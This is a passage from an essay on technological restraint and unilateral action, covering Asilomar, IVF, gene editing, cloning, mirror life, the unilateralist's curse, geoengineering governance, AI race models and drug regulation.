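The worry spread as the technique became easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. They wrote as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had no power to stop anyone. As far as anyone knows, university scientists complied.

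The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few were still too dangerous to do. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Britain and other countries set up their own systems. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held up some of the research for several months while a panel of residents studied it, then let it go ahead with extra safeguards.

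No accident occurred, and new evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. From 1979, the institutes relaxed their guidelines until most experiments were exempt. By 1982, American patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

Asilomar is the usual example of scientists successfully asking one another to wait, and on safety it deserves its reputation. The scientists stopped before anyone was hurt and relaxed the restrictions when the evidence changed. But it was an unusually easy case, because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and the full pause lasted only about seven months. The organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and the public had almost no part in the decision.

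Laboratories working in secret did not observe this restraint. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began using genetic engineering in a huge biological weapons programme, though it had joined the treaty that banned such weapons. AI Impacts cites this research as its best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thinks it can get away with it.

### In vitro fertilisation

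With in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. In 1971 the British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, a public funder, for long-term support. The council refused. Its advisers wanted to see the method tested in monkeys first, and they worried that the babies might be abnormal. They also considered infertility a low priority when governments were more concerned about overpopulation, and they disliked the pair's appearances in the press.

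The refusal to fund the work did not ban it, so Edwards, Steptoe and the nurse and embryologist Jean Purdy continued at a small hospital near Oldham, largely with money from an American donor. Louise Brown was born in July 1978, after about a hundred failed embryo transfers.

Regulation came later in Britain. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, Parliament passed a law in 1990, and a national authority began to license clinics the following year. It also enforces a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. In the United States, an ethics board had to review any federally funded IVF research. The board found such research acceptable in 1979, but the government then let it lapse and funded no IVF research. Private clinics went ahead, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. More than ten million people worldwide have now been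 born through IVF.

Edwards and Steptoe were right about IVF, but that alone doesn't show they were right not to wait for general approval. Their critics' fears were reasonable in 1971, when nobody had data on the health of children conceived this way. If the babies had been seriously ill, we would remember the same decision as reckless. The decision was tolerable because a failure would have affected only a small number of families and doctors could have stopped. The children could not consent, however, which is also the problem with the next case.

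### Heritable gene editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made such changes much easier. That year the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

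This is about as close as scientists have come to saying that a technology needs everyone's permission. But the statement did not define consensus, specify which society had to reach it, or name anyone who could declare that it had been reached. In 2017 a less restrictive report from the American academies suggested that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions and with continuing public discussion.

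In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a simple way to keep it from infecting a child at conception. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and at the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

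In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years on heritable gene editing in humans. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad consensus among its own people. By then, even supporters of a moratorium had stopped asking for a single worldwide decision. No treaty followed, but around seventy countries already prohibited heritable editing through law or policy, and the US Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

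The prohibition is now under more commercial pressure. In 2025 several start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they were pursuing embryo editing to prevent disease. Preventive announced $30 million in funding and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. The press reported that the company had looked at countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members have a commercial reason to want one, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their separate business of treating patients with genetic changes that their children do not inherit.

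No edited births have been publicly confirmed since the Chinese cases, which suggests that punishment and professional disgrace have had some effect. But they did not stop the first attempt, which outsiders learned about only after the twins were born. And most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so few families have needed editing badly enough to challenge the ban.

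### Cloning and mirror life

People can hold back from using a technology even after treaty talks fail, as they have with reproductive cloning, which makes a baby with the same genes as an existing person. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, France and Germany asked the UN in 2001 to ban this kind of cloning. Almost every government agreed, but the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and China allowed. The treaty talks collapsed. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

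More than twenty years later, nobody has proved that a cloned baby exists. National laws have helped prevent cloning, and so has a lack of demand. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a parent who accepted similar odds would get a child with no special advantage. Countries' own reluctance seems to have done what the treaty was meant to do. Grace points out that they have largely avoided cloning and genetically modifying people, even though they haven't explicitly coordinated.

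Some scientists stopped pursuing mirror life before anyone knew how to make it. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and would have few natural enemies. They thought it was at least ten years away. Several of them had been working towards creating one, or had hoped to, but gave up that goal. They asked others not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

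So far researchers appear to have refrained from building a complete mirror cell, but they have given up little by doing so, because most of the expected medical uses need only mirror molecules, which the warning did not oppose. Researchers still disagree about how close to a complete cell they should go, including whether to build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. The agreement will be harder to keep if one of those intermediate steps turns out to be valuable.

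### When restraint lasted

Of the factors in these histories, weak demand is the most consistently associated with lasting restraint. Hardly anyone wants a cloned child or a mirror bacterium, and embryo testing meets most of the need for gene editing. Infertile couples wanted IVF badly and had few alternatives, so private money replaced the public grant. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had an ally's protection as a partial substitute. This agrees with what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes. Laws and disapproval can still determine whether a technology is used when demand is moderate, and governments can sometimes reduce demand by offering something else.

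Having few suppliers and visible activity matters most for controlling a technology when demand for it is strong. A country that wants a bomb must obtain uranium or plutonium and build large plants, so exporters can refuse to sell and inspectors have something to look for. An embryologist needs only a laboratory and a willing couple, so there is less to withhold or detect. AI is a mixed case. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, which is why some people propose copying nuclear inspection. But AI Impacts warns that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

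Shared fear can quickly produce restraint without any law, as it did in 1974 and 2024. It is most effective when the people who could do the work are afraid of it, and the restraint weakens if nothing bad happens. The weakening was good for recombinant DNA, because the fears turned out to be exaggerated. In 1946 the Americans and the Soviets both feared nuclear war, but they also feared each other and could not agree on who should take the first risk.

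Maas observes that states and companies have found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, or that belonged to a single institution. Neither is true of AI, which is in strong demand and whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next. He still thinks history gives some reason to be less pessimistic about restraint, but he doesn't claim it offers a reliable plan.

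How much restraint a technology needs depends on how much harm a single violation could do. The ban on gene editing survived He Jiankui's violation because he edited only three children and then went to prison. Nine nuclear powers are dangerous, but far less so than twenty-five would be. A single release of mirror bacteria might be irreversible, and imprisoning the person responsible would not contain the bacteria.

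## What goes wrong when each actor decides alone?

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA experiments would have been much less effective if one capable laboratory had disagreed and continued them. When each actor decides alone, the most enthusiastic one can decide for everybody. Philosophers and economists have modelled several versions of this problem, including one in which all the actors mean well.

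### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several actors who could each start the same project alone. The project's value to the world is the same whoever starts it, and every actor wants it to go ahead only if that value is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each actor estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The actors' errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

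When several actors can each start a project alone, the highest estimate of its value decides whether it happens. The average of their estimates will probably be about right, but the highest is usually too high. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more actors there are, the more likely one of them is to wrongly start a harmful project.

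Suppose the true value *V* is negative, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an actor's error is no greater than *x*. Each actor wrongly proceeds with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* actors does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If a project has a true value of −1, and the errors in actors' estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, an actor proceeds only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five actors all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one proceeds 58% of the time. With ten actors, at least one proceeds 82% of the time. If the five held a majority vote instead, the project would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, which happens 3% of the time.

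Requiring everyone to agree would prevent even more bad projects, but it would also block good ones, because the most pessimistic actor would decide for everyone instead of the most optimistic. If a project's true value is +1, each actor supports it 84% of the time, so all five agree only 42% of the time. With twenty actors, the project would go ahead 3% of the time.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
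|---|---|---|
| Any one can start it | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A mistaken release can be more serious than a mistaken veto, because a country can reverse its veto the next year but the release may be permanent. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits before him but had not.

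### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning people in this position should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity.

Actors can follow it by sharing their evidence before they decide. If the five in the example averaged their estimates, they would wrongly proceed only about 1% of the time. But actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the dangerous act is sharing information, such as how to make a virus more contagious. People can also disagree about the same evidence.

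An actor who can't consult the others can still reduce the curse by being more cautious. It should ask what the project is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest, because its decision makes no difference if somebody else is going ahead anyway. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. With four actors, this precaution cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But the actors have to know roughly how many of them there are, and few people could do the calculation for a real project.

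The remaining option is deference, in which actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide whether to act on them. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk to the chance that one person makes a mistake. More sensibly, actors could obey existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote among everyone able to start the project. If a vote is impossible, each could imagine how it would turn out and follow that result.

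Deferring to national law can fail when a project affects the whole world. If every actor obeys its own country's laws, the country most optimistic about the project will allow it, and the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries. American licences for the international seabed could have this effect.

A vote also requires deciding who should take part. If only the three companies able to build something could vote, two of them could approve it against the wishes of millions of people it would affect. Countries that never developed a technology because they thought it was dangerous would have no vote either, which would tilt the result towards going ahead. And it seems unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to proceed whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

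### How often does the curse matter?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics behind the curse but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer predicts side effects, because later trials are meant to find them. A market economy also needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s when governments were not equipped to control pollution. He puts future AI in all three groups.

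This is a good reply, and for medicine it suggests the veto may be the greater danger. Several bodies can each block a trial of an ageing drug. If four bodies each judged the trial as accurately as the actors in the example, all four would approve a good trial just half the time.

Another reply is that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites examples such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in almost every area. It advises people who want to stop a project to explain the specific harm they expect.

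These examples are weaker than they look. Tubman and Schindler were resisting people who did not share their aims, so the model doesn't apply to them. Semmelweis could try hand-washing in one clinic and stop if it failed. Petrov prevented a possible disaster by holding back. But the general point about history is harder to dismiss, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede much of it. In a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, they admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. The published version leaves Galileo out.

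The draft suggests several explanations for this history. People may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Past societies may also have been so conformist that the curse usefully pushed them the other way. If so, removing it could make things worse wherever that conformity remains. Humanity may also have been lucky. If thousands of separate decisions amounted to one large bet on science, winning that bet doesn't prove it was wise. The draft also warns that the principle could help groups that ought not to cooperate, such as the bosses of a criminal cartel.

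The strength of the curse depends on the model's assumptions. Real actors read the same reports and often make the same mistakes. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds falls from 58% to about 41%. But voters are also more likely to be wrong together, so the chance that a majority approves the harmful project rises from 3% to about 11%. A comment on the LessWrong essay similarly argues that when a population takes its opinions from a single guru, the majority represents only one opinion, and the few people who disagree may have better evidence.

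Selfish motives can make it more or less likely that somebody goes ahead. If each of the five expects a private gain worth half as much as the project's harm to the world, and adds that gain to its estimate, somebody goes ahead 84% of the time. If each instead expects a private loss of the same size, the figure is 29%. The curse is therefore worst for projects that profit their developers and harm others.

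### When the keenest country sets the level

Countries may also disagree because they want different things. One with failing harvests might want a cooler planet, while another is happy with its climate. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, models an intervention that affects everybody, costs almost nothing and is hard to undo. He had in mind spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of solar geoengineering that he thought might cost around $8 billion a year. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

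Countries tend to do too little to cut emissions, but they may do too much to cool the planet with airborne particles, because this is cheap. The country that wants the most cooling can keep adding particles until it is satisfied, and the others have to live with the result. Weitzman calls this country the dominant free driver.

He then works out which voting rule would produce a better level. If a person wants the amount *x* and the world gets *y*, that person's loss is λ for each extra unit and 1 − λ for each missing unit. Weitzman assumes that λ is more than ½ because overdoing geoengineering is probably more dangerous than underdoing it.

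Now suppose the world considers a slight increase. Let *F* be the share of people who already have as much as they want. Each of them loses λ per unit, and everyone else gains 1 − λ. The total loss therefore changes by

λ*F* − (1 − λ)(1 − *F*) = *F* − (1 − λ).

The increase is worth making only if *F* is less than 1 − λ, which means the share of people who want it is greater than λ. So if any increase needs a majority of λ, voters will stop at the level that does the least total harm. For the same reason, a share of 1 − λ should be enough to lower the level.

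Weitzman suggests treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. This makes λ equal to ¾, so an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a decrease needs one-quarter. He admits the number is somewhat arbitrary.

Imagine five countries of equal size that want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. If each can act alone, the free driver sets the world's level at 10. Under Weitzman's rule, four of the five support going from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only three support going from 1 to 2, so the level stays at 1. The combined loss for one person from each country is 25.5 when the level is 10 and 3.75 when it is 1.

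The result depends on everyone having the same λ. The model also treats stopping as harmless, but a sudden halt after decades of cooling could make temperatures rise rapidly. Letting a quarter of the voters order a cut might therefore be dangerous.

The hardest problem is getting countries to join. Weitzman suggests votes might be proportional to population. India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a cut. The United States would have about 4% of the votes, although it is one of the countries best able to act alone. Weitzman says he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit.

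### Solar geoengineering today

Weitzman thought any determined country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet if nobody opposed it. But other countries probably would oppose it. In a 2025 study presented in the Salata Institute's *New paper*, Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith estimate that lowering global temperatures by 1°C by mid-century would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage. Only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. The institute's later article, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), also reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

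If this is right, the free-driver problem mostly concerns two governments, and an agreement between them would matter more than a world vote. But Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, argue that large numbers of people outside government could collectively carry it out, perhaps with a state's secret support, and that governments might find this very hard to control. Such an effort would still need an enormous number of participants to have much effect.

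Private efforts so far are tiny or have not reached deployment. Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". It had released about 0.1 tons of the gas by the time it answered a demand for information from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The eruption of Pinatubo released more than 10 million tons. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, but *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that it has 13 months of cash left.

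Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. It has raised $75 million and hired Washington lobbyists (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*), and it wants governments as customers. In May 2026 it described its technology, which uses tiny specks of silica, in six studies. Its chief executive has said the company will not deploy the particles until governments authorise it. He also told DW that there would be no outdoor testing for now, although the company had earlier planned contained outdoor experiments from April 2026. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* cites press reports that the company had already released test particles at low altitude by 2023.

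With few rules to follow, Stardust published its own safety principles in April, according to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026). Its business gives it a reason to wait for permission, since only governments are likely to pay for cooling the planet, but permission from one rich government would be enough.

Governments are mostly paying for research on solar geoengineering or avoiding the subject. Britain has a £56.8 million programme that includes a few small outdoor experiments. Harvard gave up its planned experiment in 2024 after years of argument over governance and consent. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against state and federal bans on research. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former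 United Nations official who says American and European policymakers are considering the technology more seriously than they admit in public.

Geoengineering is also becoming respectable among researchers and funders. More than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026, but Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

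There is no sign yet of anything like Weitzman's assembly. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that countries have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. It also explains why agreement is difficult. Climate models show that the particles would cool some regions more than others and change rainfall, but the models disagree about whether some places would become wetter or drier. A government can't easily vote for its preferred level if it doesn't know what that level would do to its farms. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason for restraint and concludes that international law weighs against using the technology at all.

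### Racing to be first

Actors can also cause a disaster that none of them wants and all of them can foresee. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how this can happen with a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Commercial AI developers face a less extreme version of this pressure.

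Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

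The easiest case to solve is one where every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leading team is ahead of its closest rival by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The rival can draw level by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning this way. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The rival will therefore try to overtake if *es* is greater than Δ. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*, so a small lead or strong enmity forces it to take risks.

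If teams know only their own capability, *c*, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of teams. If they don't know even their own capability, they all choose *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 4. Setting μ to 4 means that skill can matter up to four times as much as abandoning safety completely.

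| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The danger also usually grows when teams know how strong they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

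There are exceptions when enmity is low, meaning that teams hardly mind who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of three is likely to be more capable than the best of two. When skill also matters less, telling teams about their rivals can make them safer than if each knew only about itself.

The teams already understand the risk, so a majority vote of better-informed experts would not fix this problem. The teams need a reason to stop competing. Sharing the benefits of success would reduce enmity between them, and merging teams would leave fewer competitors.

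The finding about information concerns how capable the teams are. The model contains no agreements and no way to check a rival's safety, so it can't show whether inspections would help. It also assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety never helps a team to win. In a real market, customers may avoid an unsafe product, and developers can sometimes learn from a small accident before they cause a large one.

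### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some future technology could make this freedom to act disastrous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be due more to luck than to care. Once a ball is drawn, humanity can't put it back.

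Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve its hardest coordination problems, and at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. He describes four kinds of danger under these conditions.

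- **Easy mass destruction (type 1).** A technology lets individuals or small groups kill enormous numbers of people. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful (type 2a).** A few states can devastate the world and have a reason to do it, for example because whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons and escape retaliation.
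- **Small harms from many people (type 2b).** Each person gains from doing something slightly damaging, and the total is catastrophic. Global warming would be like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
- **Hidden danger (type 0).** People use a technology without knowing that it will cause a disaster. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misunderstood one of the reactions.

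Each danger needs a different kind of control. A treaty between a few powers might deal with a first-strike weapon. If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, a treaty would do little unless every government could also watch its citizens closely. Limiting small harms from many people requires a tax or rule that nearly every country enforces. A hidden danger calls for testing and moving slowly. Asking more people for permission might not help here, because they could all share the same mistaken belief.

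Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. Not having drawn one so far is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since earlier inventors had far less power than people may have in future. But the hypothesis is hard to test before a disaster happens, and defences may improve along with weapons. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance as possible protections, but accepts that a world authority with such powers could itself become a catastrophe. His argument is a reason to prepare such controls for technologies that show signs of being this dangerous, but a much weaker reason to require global permission for every powerful technology.

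## What is the case for letting many actors decide?

Few technologies could devastate civilisation in the way Bostrom imagines. Waiting for permission to develop the others also does harm, and supporters of decentralised action think it usually does more harm than it prevents.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when damage might be serious or irreversible. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, notes that more states have accepted this version than any other. The strong form requires whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. This form also applies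 to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*.

Thierer (2014) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that "innovation allowed" should be the default, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology before it has done harm.

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution is "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a regulator blocks an ageing drug until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die whom the drug would have saved. Nobody can prove that the delay is harmless either, so the principle forbids the delay as well as the drug.

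Stirling replies that precaution applies equally to every option, including inaction. He sees precaution as a way to steer innovation towards better alternatives by taking time to gather more information and compare the options. He also points out that ordinary risk assessment depends on value judgements, such as how much protection people should have, and that equally authoritative studies of the same risk can reach very different results.

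This is a good defence of the weak form, but it means giving up the strong one. If officials have to examine a delay as carefully as a launch, they can't choose between the two on precaution alone when there is little evidence. Thierer accepts restrictions when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He and Stirling disagree mainly about what should happen while nobody knows whether it will.

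### What no committee can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving decisions to many people in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and millions of people each hold a little of it. A central planner can't collect it all, partly because statistics leave out such details and partly because the details keep changing.

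Some knowledge about a new technology doesn't exist until somebody tries it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that freedom matters because nobody can tell beforehand who will make the best use of it. If many people try different things, others can copy what works and drop what doesn't. A committee that must approve each attempt can only consider the uses its members can imagine.

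Thierer's main example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. In 1982, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook warned students that sending commercial email over the internet's predecessor was antisocial and illegal. Thierer thinks the officials behind the ban meant well but couldn't foresee what they were preventing. Online shops, search engines and social networks appeared after the ban ended.

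The example is weaker as an argument against public direction in general, since the American government paid for the early network. It is also an easy case, because a failed website costs its owners money and does little harm to anyone else. Hayek's argument works best when failures are small, easy to see, and fall mostly on people who chose the risk. Medicine is a harder case. Seidman, a political scientist, observes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that a doctor who simply prescribes a drug learns little about whether it works, because finding out usually takes a large controlled trial.

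### Vetoes and the price of delay

A good project is less likely to go ahead when more people can veto it, and the best evidence for this also comes from medicine. Officials, like the ethics boards that obstructed the covid vaccine trials, may have more to fear from approving a bad project than from blocking a good one. Seidman quotes a commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, but said that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. According to FDA staff, one sceptical official had the power to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

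Economists have tried to measure the harm caused by delay by studying a 1962 law on drug approval. Before then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed time. The new law required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over human trials. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but about 20,000 Americans had received it as an experimental drug, and ten babies had deformities as a result.

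Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. A model he fitted to the earlier years predicted about 41 a year for the later ones, and he attributed the whole difference to the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million from weaker price competition. Patients avoided wasting perhaps $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, though he thought the true saving was much smaller. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the medicines they bought.

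Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model could not explain, including any extra caution among companies after thalidomide. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had different rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the American law had at least doubled the cost of a new drug, but that other causes had also raised costs in both countries.

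Peltzman also claimed that an arbitrary limit on new drugs would have done about as well as the law, but his own figures fit this poorly. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper one, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. His paper also leaves out drug safety, which he discussed elsewhere.

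The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. Peltzman mentioned one of the British drugs, the heart medicine practolol, at a Senate hearing in 1973. Within a few years its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

Later evidence also supports both sides. The anti-regulation page *Quotations* cites a 1985 estimate by Dale Gieringer that FDA delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra strictness prevented at most 10,000 casualties. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. But Harvard News Office (2008) reports Daniel Carpenter's finding that drugs the FDA rushed to approve just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to come off the market later for safety reasons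 as drugs it approved more slowly.

How strict a regulator should be may depend on the disease. A trial can wrongly suggest that a useless drug works or that an effective one doesn't. Regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance of the first mistake. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which chance of that mistake would harm patients least overall. An earlier version with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the method.

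Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a good one. Assume that half of all candidate drugs work. Ignoring harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is

½(*c*₁α + *c*₂β),

where *c*₁ is the harm from a useless drug's side effects and *c*₂ is the harm from going without a good drug. On a scale where death counts as 1, Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every disease. They put *c*₂ at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, but only 0.05 for prostate cancer. The worse the disease, the more it makes sense to risk approving a useless drug in order to avoid missing a good one.

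| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% |

The figures for the two cancers come from the 2019 study and the others from the earlier version. They depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If so, about one in five drugs approved for pancreatic cancer at the suggested threshold would be useless. If only one in ten candidates worked, about 70% would be useless.

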